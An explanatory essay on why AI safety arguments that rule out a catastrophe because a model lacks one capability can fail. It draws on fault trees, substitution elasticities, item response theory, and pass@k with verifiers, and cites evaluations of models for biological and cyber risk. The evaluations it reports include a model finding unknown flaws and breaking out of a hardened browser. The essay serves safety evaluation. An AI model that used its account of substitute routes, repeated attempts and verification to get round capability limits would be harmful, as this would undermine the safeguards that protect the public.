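# How substitute routes and compensating capabilities defeat safety limits placed on a single AI capability

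## Ruling out a danger by showing that one ability is missing

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has to judge whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. One of the most common ways to argue that it could not is to name an ability the catastrophe requires and show that the model lacks it. This argument is attractive because abilities are easier to test than catastrophes. But it can fail even when every test result is correct, either because there is another way to cause the same catastrophe or because the model or its user is strong enough in other respects to get by with very little of the missing ability.

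### From a test score to a claim of safety

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do at its best. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks and count how many it gets right. A *capability* here means something an AI system can do, as measured on a defined task with stated tools and a stated budget. The definition includes these conditions because the same model scores differently when they change.

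Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that have the same weights (the numbers that training sets) but differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. One is GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, and the other is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists released in October 2026. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, taking the most frequent of 32 answers to each question, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%, so most of the gap presumably comes from refusals rather than a difference in knowledge. OpenAI tries to correct for this by also computing a score that counts each refusal as a right answer. On the day it released Rosalind, the company also lowered one of Astra's older biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the evaluators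 had left web search on for Astra but off for the models it was compared with.

Someone then has to draw a conclusion about safety from the score. Engineers in several industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how an AI developer could write one and sorts the arguments into four families. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting (inability), that it cannot cause the harm under the restrictions and monitoring placed on it (control), that it would not cause the harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

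In practice, companies relied mostly on the first of these, the *inability argument*, usually without writing it down. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. The reasoning was that a model doing badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. But the low scores didn't last. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview was getting 75% on the benchmark's questions about errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

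Written out properly, the inability argument has more parts than the quiz version suggests. Clymer and colleagues give it six:

1. A red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, meant to be such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
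3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after its developers train it specifically to pass.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability is there.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

Parts 3 to 5 are about the system, while the others are about how the harm can come about. A developer could test the model for years without learning whether the list of strategies was complete. Clymer and colleagues wrote that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy and will probably not find the best scaffolding (also called a *harness*), the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. They suggested that developers instead make the weaker argument that improvements in scaffolding will be small,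 or that someone will monitor them and reassess.

### Necessity and shortfall

Reduced to a single ability, the argument has two premises. The *necessity premise* is that the harm requires a certain capability at or above a certain level. The *shortfall premise* is that the system is below that level. With C for the capability and L for the level:

- If the system can cause the harm, then C ≥ L.
- C < L.
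- Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

A *single-capability bound* is a claim that rules out an outcome because one capability stays below a stated level. The logic of such a claim is valid.

Suppose two parents who are going away for the weekend conclude that their daughter can't get to a party in the next town because she can't drive, when in fact she could take a bus. She has failed her driving test three times, and the best examiners would fail her again even if they had a month and a private track to test her on. The shortfall premise, that she can't drive, is therefore true. Measuring her driving more exactly wouldn't help the parents, because their mistake is in the necessity premise, that she has to drive to get there.

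A *route* is a set of capabilities that together are enough to produce an outcome, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. The parents had thought of the route that includes driving. The bus is a *substitute route*, a route to the same outcome that doesn't use the bounded capability.

Suppose the bus isn't running and the daughter takes the family car. She keeps failing her driving test because she can't parallel park or join a motorway, but she is patient and knows the back lanes, so she gets there by driving at twenty kilometres an hour on empty roads. This is *compensation*, where strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another within the same route. She did need to be able to drive, but not well enough to pass the test, and her parents were wrong to treat the test's standard as the minimum she needed for the trip.

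When other abilities can compensate for a weak one, measuring the weak ability is still useful, but the level that counts as safe drops as the others improve. If a substitute route doesn't need that ability at all, measuring it can't rule out the danger, and evaluators have to look for other routes. Preventing the outcome by withholding abilities requires withholding a *blocking set*, a set of capabilities that includes at least one from every route.

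Some necessity premises are still very good. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge. He describes the distance to a harmful outcome as a ladder and stresses that nobody starts at the bottom. A state laboratory already has staff, money and equipment, so a model's lack of some ability offers no protection if the laboratory has that ability itself. A necessity premise should therefore also specify who the user is.

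Finding out which ability is necessary takes testing, and the obvious guess can be wrong. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did actual laboratory work, and the models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage task. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that the participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the feel for bench work that text conveys badly, was not the only barrier. A model that only produces text could do little about that lack however much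 it knew, so a shortage of trained hands might last for many years, but wrong advice is a problem that the next model is likely to reduce.

### Where inability claims stand in 2026

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Some of these arguments failed later than he predicted, and others still hold.

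The clearest case of a developer giving up on ruling out a danger is in cybersecurity. OpenAI sorts its models by level of dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, where Critical is the level above High. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches Critical if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

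Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on that set, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine.

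OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. By then the company's case for safety rested on other things: training the model to refuse (it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol), restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities, monitors that can halt unauthorised actions, and evidence that the model respects the limits of its task. In the 2024 vocabulary, these are control and trustworthiness arguments.

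In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer claim that their leading models fall below the lower danger threshold, but they still claim that the models fall below the higher one. Infobae reports that OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6 as High but not Critical. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of CB-2 because its recurring failures "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise".

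That is a shortfall premise. Three weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had paired it with the necessity premise, saying that the model fell short of replacing rare expert talent, "which is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and did not rely on it alone, releasing Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with biological safeguards. It had already become less confident by June, when it called the same verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

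According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to depend on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now depends on whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it adds a necessity premise to the threshold. A model that helped such a team in some other way, without replacing the specialists, could have met the older threshold but would arguably fall below the newer one.

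Evidence for the shortfall comes largely from exercises with human teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found no automated CB-2 test newer than one that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that without the model they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model is below CB-2 but complained that nobody knows what result would have put it above. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures,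 and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's methods would give warning before that happens. Much of his worry is about compensation, in which something else supplies the judgment that the model lacks.

Zvi disputes outright a second inability claim, which is that Anthropic's models have not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model is far from substituting for its researchers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development that AI could account for. The first point would be weak support for the second, since a laboratory might double its pace without replacing anybody. For Mythos 5.2, Zvi cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up this work inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. The estimate is for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in capability.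 He argues that because the central figure is so close to 2, Anthropic can't be confident that it is below the threshold.

Inability also remains one part of larger arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves much the same purpose as the sixth part of the 2024 argument, since the rest of the case covers only the dangers that somebody thought to model.

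OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap in biology. Its system card for GPT-6.2, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, includes an exploratory test of whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI says it ran the test because open-ended scientific creativity could open threat-relevant lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". A score for general inventiveness is a loose proxy for that danger, but a red team can't write a specific test for a line of research it hasn't thought of.

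## Why several routes defeat a limit on one ability

Even if a red team listed every route to some harm, a limit on one ability could rule the harm out only if every route used that ability. The limit might still fail if other abilities could compensate for the limited one.

### Routes as an OR of ANDs

In logical terms, AND joins the capabilities within a route, because the route needs all of them, and OR joins the routes, because any one is enough. The daughter in the earlier example can get to her party if (she can drive AND she has the car) OR (she can read a timetable AND she has the bus fare).

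Engineers have analysed accidents this way for decades with a diagram called a *fault tree*. An unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, goes at the top, and the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it go below. The handbook on the method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, grew out of a course the agency began teaching in 1975. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from a research institute for the electricity industry, defines a *cut set* as a combination of basic events that makes the top event true. Analysts ignore any cut set that contains an unnecessary event, and each minimal cut set that remains is a route.

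Engineers call a blocking set a *path set*. PTC's software documentation page *Qualitative Analysis* defines it as a set of events such that, if none of them occurs, the top event can't occur. The names swap when engineers diagram a system's success instead of its failure, so a "cut set" in one textbook may be a blocking set in another.

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) brought this kind of diagram to computer security, with an attacker's goal in place of the accident. Schneier thought the word "security" meant little until someone had answered questions such as "Secure from whom?" A necessity premise has to specify the user for much the same reason.

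*How hard can it be?* (2024) analyses a real hacking campaign known as Wocao. The attackers had three minimal ways into a network. They could exploit either of two known flaws in JBoss, a piece of server software, or they could obtain valid login details and connect through the VPN. Patching one flaw would have left two ways in. To keep the attackers out, a defender had to patch both flaws and secure either the logins or the VPN, at least three measures in total.

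The paper adds that systems with many minimal attacks may be especially vulnerable. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the overlap between attacks matters more than their number. For example, a system with a thousand minimal attacks that all require the same password is easier to defend than one with two minimal attacks that share no steps.

Real attack trees have many layers, but any of them can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs. As *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) sets out formally, the ANDs in the shortest such formula are exactly the minimal attacks. A bound that denies a single capability C breaks only the routes that contain C, so it makes the outcome impossible if and only if every route contains C. The necessity premise of an inability argument is the claim that every route does.

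### Four capabilities and three routes

Consider an invented outcome that involves four capabilities:

- recall (R), knowing the relevant facts from training;
- search (S), finding the relevant facts somewhere else;
- planning (P), working out a sequence of steps in advance;
- verification (V), telling a procedure that works from one that doesn't.

The outcome has three routes. A system can plan from what it remembers, {R, P}. It can plan from what it looks up, {S, P}. Or it can skip the planning, look up a large number of ready-made procedures and check which of them works, {S, V}. As a formula:

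Outcome = (R AND P) OR (S AND P) OR (S AND V)

No capability is in all three routes, so limiting any single capability cannot rule out the outcome. Removing all of the model's knowledge of the subject would leave both routes that use search, and removing its ability to plan would leave the route {S, V}.

The smallest blocking sets have two members, and there are three of them: {R, S}, {P, S} and {P, V}. The other three pairs each leave a route open. Denying R and V, for instance, doesn't touch {S, P}. The blocking sets become visible when the same formula is rewritten as an AND of ORs:

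Outcome = (R OR S) AND (P OR S) AND (P OR V)

Each bracket is a blocking set. The formula also shows that the outcome requires recall or search, but not recall in particular. A safety argument can rest on this weaker premise if its author also shows a shortfall in both abilities.

To see how much a partial limit achieves, suppose each capability independently has a 50% chance of being adequate for its part in a route. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, 8 complete at least one route, so the outcome has a 50% chance of being reachable.

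| Capabilities denied | Routes left | Probability that the outcome is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| None | {R, P}, {S, P}, {S, V} | 0.5 |
| R | {S, P}, {S, V} | 0.375 |
| V | {R, P}, {S, P} | 0.375 |
| P | {S, V} | 0.25 |
| S | {R, P} | 0.25 |
| R and V | {S, P} | 0.25 |
| R and S, P and S, or P and V | None | 0 |

Denying P or S does more than denying R or V because P and S each appear in two routes. Denying two capabilities can be no better than denying one. If planning (P) is already denied, also denying recall (R) changes nothing, because recall is useful only together with planning.

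Halving a risk is worthwhile, but it falls far short of supporting an inability argument. The benefit of denying one capability also shrinks as models improve. If each capability has a 90% chance of being adequate, the probability of reaching the outcome is 0.972. Denying recall lowers it to 0.891, a cut of about 8%, compared with 25% before. Denying planning cuts it by about 17%, compared with 50%. Denying a blocking set still reduces the probability to zero, however good the remaining capabilities are.

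This analysis assumes that the three routes are the only ones. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that AI systems can generate failure paths missing from the diagram. If {R, V} were a fourth route, {P, S} would no longer be a blocking set.

### When capabilities rise and fall together

The independence assumption is unrealistic because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. This correlation makes a low score more reassuring, but it also makes deliberately removing an ability less useful.

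In the extreme case, the four capabilities are either all adequate or all inadequate, with a 50% chance of each, so the outcome is again reachable with probability 0.5. If a tester finds that a model's recall is inadequate, its other capabilities must be inadequate too, and the probability falls to zero. But if a developer removes a model's recall, the probability stays at 0.5, because in half of all cases the other capabilities are adequate and the model can still reach the outcome through search.

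The same effect occurs, though less strongly, when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose that 80% of models have either all four capabilities or none, and that in the other 20% the capabilities are independent. If a test finds recall inadequate, the probability that the outcome is reachable is 0.075. If someone deliberately removes recall, the probability is 0.475. The model lacks recall in both cases, but only a natural lack of recall is evidence that its other capabilities are weak too.

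AI companies use, or would like to use, both kinds of limit. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe inability arguments that Google DeepMind bases on low test scores. They also say that removing a dangerous capability would be ideal but has remained technically elusive. If developers learn to remove a capability cleanly, they won't be able to interpret the resulting low score as they would an ordinary model's.

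Negative correlation between substitutes is worse for safety than independence. If every model that lacks recall has search, and vice versa, while planning and verification stay independent, the probability that the outcome is reachable rises from 0.5 to 0.625, because each model then has at least one way of getting the facts.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, covering 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning-effort setting.) Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. A single underlying score accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports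 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same leaderboard, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

Much of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Among models released in the same month, capabilities should therefore be less closely linked than one would expect from the figure of 0.79.

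Benchmark scores also show signs of a second dimension. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest. Several factors predicted slightly better than one, but one factor did better with another family of prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability number to each model but acknowledges that a single number can't describe a model fully. It cites an earlier analysis by Burnham that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

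Overall, this is decent evidence that a model that does badly on one ability is probably not outstanding at the others. It is weaker evidence about the models that matter most for safety, because correlations describe models in general and an inability argument is about one particular model. That model may have had part of its training data filtered out, or it may come with tools that make up for what it lacks.

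### How far one capability can make up for another

So far each capability has been either adequate or not. In reality it comes in degrees, which leaves room for compensation. Economists have a standard way of describing how far this can go, which they developed for questions such as how far a factory can replace workers with machines. For two inputs x and y that matter equally, the *constant-elasticity function* is

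Y = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the levels of two capabilities, and Y is what they achieve together. The units are chosen so that Y = 1 when x and y are both 1, and Y = 1 can stand for the level at which the harm becomes possible. The number ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one capability replaces the other. Economists usually convert it to the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of zero means neither capability can replace the other, and a higher elasticity means easier replacement.

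At ρ = 1, Y is the ordinary average of x and y, so each unit of one makes up for a unit of the other. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches √(xy). At ρ = −1, Y is the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y). As ρ goes to minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of x and y. Baking is close to this last case, because a baker with a tenth of the flour gets a tenth of the bread, however much water there is.

If x stays at 0.1, a tenth of the normal requirement, the effect of raising y depends on ρ. At ρ = −1, Y is about 0.18 when y = 1 and 0.198 when y = 10, and it never goes above 0.2. At ρ = 0, Y is about 0.32 when y = 1, 1 when y = 10, and 10 when y = 1,000, with no ceiling. In that case, an attacker with a tenth of the usual x can reach the harmful level, Y = 1, by having ten times the usual y.

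| ρ | Elasticity | Ceiling on Y when x = 0.1 | y needed to reach Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Impossible |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 | Impossible |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 102.4 | About 20 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | None | About 2.8 |
| 1 | Infinite | None | 1.9 |

A cap on x therefore caps Y only when the elasticity is below 1. For negative ρ, the ceiling on Y is x multiplied by 2^(−1/ρ), which is twice x at ρ = −1 and 1,024 times x at ρ = −0.1. This ceiling may be far above the level at which the harm becomes possible. To keep Y below 1 for any value of y, a developer would have to limit x to 0.5 at ρ = −1, to 0.25 at ρ = −0.5, and to about 0.001 at ρ = −0.1.

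In this function, compensation becomes a substitute route when the elasticity exceeds 1. At an elasticity of 1 or less, Y is zero if x is zero, so the outcome requires some x, even if a large y can compensate for a very small x. When the elasticity is above 1, Y is positive even at x = 0, so the necessity premise is false. At ρ = 0.5, for instance, Y is a quarter of y when a system has no x at all, so y = 4 is enough for the harm.

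When several routes lead to the same outcome, each can have a different elasticity of substitution. A tight ceiling on one route gives no protection if another has no ceiling, so the route where substitution is easiest sets the limit for the whole outcome. Elasticities can also change with the time available, since someone with a year to work around a weakness will presumably find more ways to do it than someone with an afternoon.

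These numbers are not estimates. Nobody has measured an elasticity of substitution between biological knowledge and planning, for example, and the units are unclear, because twice the score on a quiz isn't twice the knowledge. "Without limit" also assumes that y itself can grow without limit. If the most capable system available has only five times the usual y, an attacker who needs ten times as much will fall short, even though the function has no upper bound. Anyone who relies on that shortfall has to monitor y too, and is no longer relying on a limit on x alone.

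### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities from test answers, can check a version of the same question against data. The field's basic tool is *item response theory*, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. When questions draw on two or more abilities, the researcher has to decide how the abilities combine. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls two abilities compensatory if one can make up for the lack of the other, and non-compensatory if it can't.

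In a *compensatory model*, the abilities are added up first, and the sum then goes through the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(correct) = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The two thetas are the test-taker's abilities, the weights a₁ and a₂ say how much the question draws on each, and d is the question's difficulty. In a *conjunctive model*, which is a common kind of non-compensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances are multiplied:

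P(correct) = logistic(θ₁ − b₁) × logistic(θ₂ − b₂)

Both models measure ability in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. That chance is 95.3% for a test-taker 3 logits above the difficulty and about 4.7% for one 3 logits below it.

The models' predictions differ most for test-takers who are strong in one ability and weak in the other. Suppose someone is 3 logits short on one ability and 3 logits above on the other. A compensatory model with equal weights adds these to zero and predicts success half the time. If the stronger ability rises to 6 logits above, the prediction becomes 95.3%. The conjunctive model predicts about 4.5% in the first case and can never exceed 4.7%, because even a perfect second ability only multiplies 4.7% by 1. A 3-logit shortfall therefore caps the chance of success if the task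 is conjunctive, but a strong enough second ability can make up for it if the task is compensatory.

Some simpler models also assume that a test-taker either has a skill or doesn't. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two that correspond to AND and OR. In DINA, a correct answer depends on having all the skills the question requires. In its disjunctive counterpart, DINO, any one of them is enough.

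### Which pattern language models follow

Most researchers who apply these models to AI choose a pattern in advance. The *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed* paper adopts DINA, a conjunctive model, on the grounds that multi-step mathematics questions commonly require several skills at once. That is a sensible guess, but the model assumes it, so the model can't be used as evidence for it.

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, assume less about how skills combine. They used a language model to label the skills that each of 9,523 benchmark questions requires, grouped the labels into 100 skills, and estimated how good 3,811 models are at each skill. A small neural network combines the skills into a chance of success. Its only constraint is that more of a skill never lowers that chance, which both compensation and conjunction satisfy. The study mainly compares its method with other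 ways of estimating ability, and doesn't test compensation against conjunction. The dataset would be awkward for that test because, after the grouping, an average question involves only 1.5 skills, and a question with one skill can't show how skills combine.

*SkillEval* predicts the answer to each question using only the skills the question is labelled with. A rival method that lets every question draw on every ability made somewhat better predictions on questions that were new to both. This bears on necessity premises, because models may sometimes reach the right answer through abilities that the labels left out. But the rival network also has at least 34 times as many adjustable parameters, which may fully explain its better predictions.

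Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, shows how steeply success can fall when a task requires meeting several constraints at once. She gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check each one. With eight constraints, the models satisfied any given one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent and concluded that the chance of complete success is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each constraint.

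Failures on individual constraints do not appear to be independent. If eight independent constraints each had a 41% chance of being satisfied, all eight would hold less than 0.1% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Averaging strong and weak models together accounts for part of the gap, but for some models the failures clearly clustered. DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied 22.4% of individual constraints across the benchmark and completed 22.4% of the tasks, so it tended to satisfy either all of a task's constraints or none. Multiplying a model's success rates on individual steps could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a multi-step harm.

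Only one recent study seems to have tested both patterns on the same language-model results. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 1,040 planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Its eight kinds of question include which actions are possible now, what an action would change, what could ever become true from the starting position, and what must happen at some point in any successful plan.

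The comparison covered nine AI models, which each answered directly, reasoned step by step first, or worked with a scratchpad of files, giving 27 test-takers in all. Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models with one to four abilities and checked how well each predicted answers held back from the fitting. The loss (lower is better) was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two compensatory abilities and 0.325 with two conjunctive ones. The model with two conjunctive abilities also scored best on two standard measures that penalise complexity. Models with three or four conjunctive abilities predicted the answers slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra parameters.

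Huang and colleagues call the two abilities *operational reasoning*, which is about the immediate effects of actions, and *structural enumeration*, which is about everything that could be reached from a given position. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, but structural enumeration hardly improved with either. If the conjunctive model is right, making an AI model larger mostly improves its operational reasoning, which can't make up for weak structural enumeration.

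However, the compensatory model was a weak comparison. It gave both abilities equal weight on every question, so its predictions depended only on their sum. This made it in effect the one-ability model, which explains why adding the second ability barely improved it. The usual compensatory model, as set out in *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025), has a separate weight for each skill on each problem, so it could have treated one question as mostly operational and another as mostly structural. The conjunctive model could do this because each question had a separate difficulty on each ability. Some of its advantage may have come from this flexibility rather than from multiplication.

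The choice of models also limits the result. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't cover the leading commercial models. On the structurally hardest quarter of problems, the largest model got 1% right with the scratchpad. When nearly every model fails a problem, the results can't show whether a much stronger ability of another kind would have helped.

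There is some evidence for a conjunctive pattern in one kind of puzzle, but no study seems to have compared the two patterns fairly. None of these studies compares them on tasks relevant to biological weapons or cyberattacks. Even with better statistics, test questions would be an imperfect guide to real outcomes, because a question fixes what the test-taker has to work with, while someone trying to cause harm can change it.

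In a follow-up experiment, for example, Huang and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of the reachable facts, computed by a conventional planning program, to help it answer the questions about what could ever become true. Its accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70%. When they asked the model to write its own program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because of mistakes in the programs. A partial list also made the model do worse than no list, and the full list brought little or no benefit on the two other kinds of structural question. But on the questions about what could become true, the model could make good use of a list that it couldn't reliably produce, so its weakness at enumeration was less of a limit on anyone who could supply the list.

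## Many attempts in place of reliability

The simplest way to make up for an unreliable ability is to try again. If every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will look harmless in a test that gives it one attempt. But 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 500 give it a 99% chance.

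When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. An attacker whose model is ten times less reliable can get the same result by running it ten times as often. In the terms of the previous section, this is compensation with an elasticity of 1. Enough attempts make up for any value of p above zero.

Repeating each step can also make a long task more reliable. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. The system completes the task 37% of the time. If it instead works out each step three times, independently, and uses the answer that at least two tries agree on, a step goes wrong only when at least two tries are wrong. That happens about 0.03% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 97% of the time for three times the work. Rerunning the whole task is less efficient, because reaching 97%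 takes eight complete runs and somebody has to identify which run worked.

Voting on each step can lower accuracy, though. If a system gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote over three tries will be right only 35% of the time.

### Coverage

*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. AI companies already use it in some safety tests. According to *CT0* (2026), OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series report results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to break into a system to find a hidden string, as pass@12 over 16 runs. The standard calculation is the probability that 12 runs picked at random from the 16 would include a success, so a challenge that the model solved once in 16 runs counts as 75% solved. *CT0* describes such scores as legitimate upper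 bounds for judging risk, but not comparable with scores from a single attempt.

Coverage depends on how success rates vary across tasks, not only on their average. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models in *Beyond Pass@k*. The first succeeds half the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, the first solves 99.9% of the tasks and the second still solves 50%. Putting the average success rate into the formula above therefore overestimates coverage, unless all the tasks are equally hard for the model.

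### Recognising a success

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt gives a right answer. To use that answer, somebody has to know which attempt was right. A *verifier* is anything that can distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one, such as a test that runs the code or a person who checks the result.

Without a verifier, the usual method is to take the most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much accuracy this loses, using a public set of 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that figure had nearly stopped rising after 64 answers. When the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more answers makes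 that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On many others, the right answer still won the vote with less than half of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found the same difficulty in agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Extra attempts at searching, coding and other long tasks made a right solution more likely to appear, but the agents often failed to pick it out. The study covered ten models of roughly the GPT-5 generation, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

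A verifier can be useful without being perfect. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and that the only sure test is expensive. A cheap verifier that passes every success and 1% of the failures would leave about 11 candidates per success, so the user would run the expensive test about 11 times instead of 1,000. If no sure test exists, the user is left with about ten failures for every success, and making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

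The lack of a verifier protects against some harms more than others. An attacker can usually find out quickly whether an exploit works, while someone trying to make a pathogen needs slow laboratory work to find out whether they have succeeded. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that the gains from extra computation appear strongest in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, where agents can check their work, and may be weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

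Cybersecurity may show a similar contrast. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of attack challenges, but made no meaningful difference on a defensive benchmark. This may be because an attacker can see when a break-in has worked, while a defender who has missed an intruder gets no sign of it.

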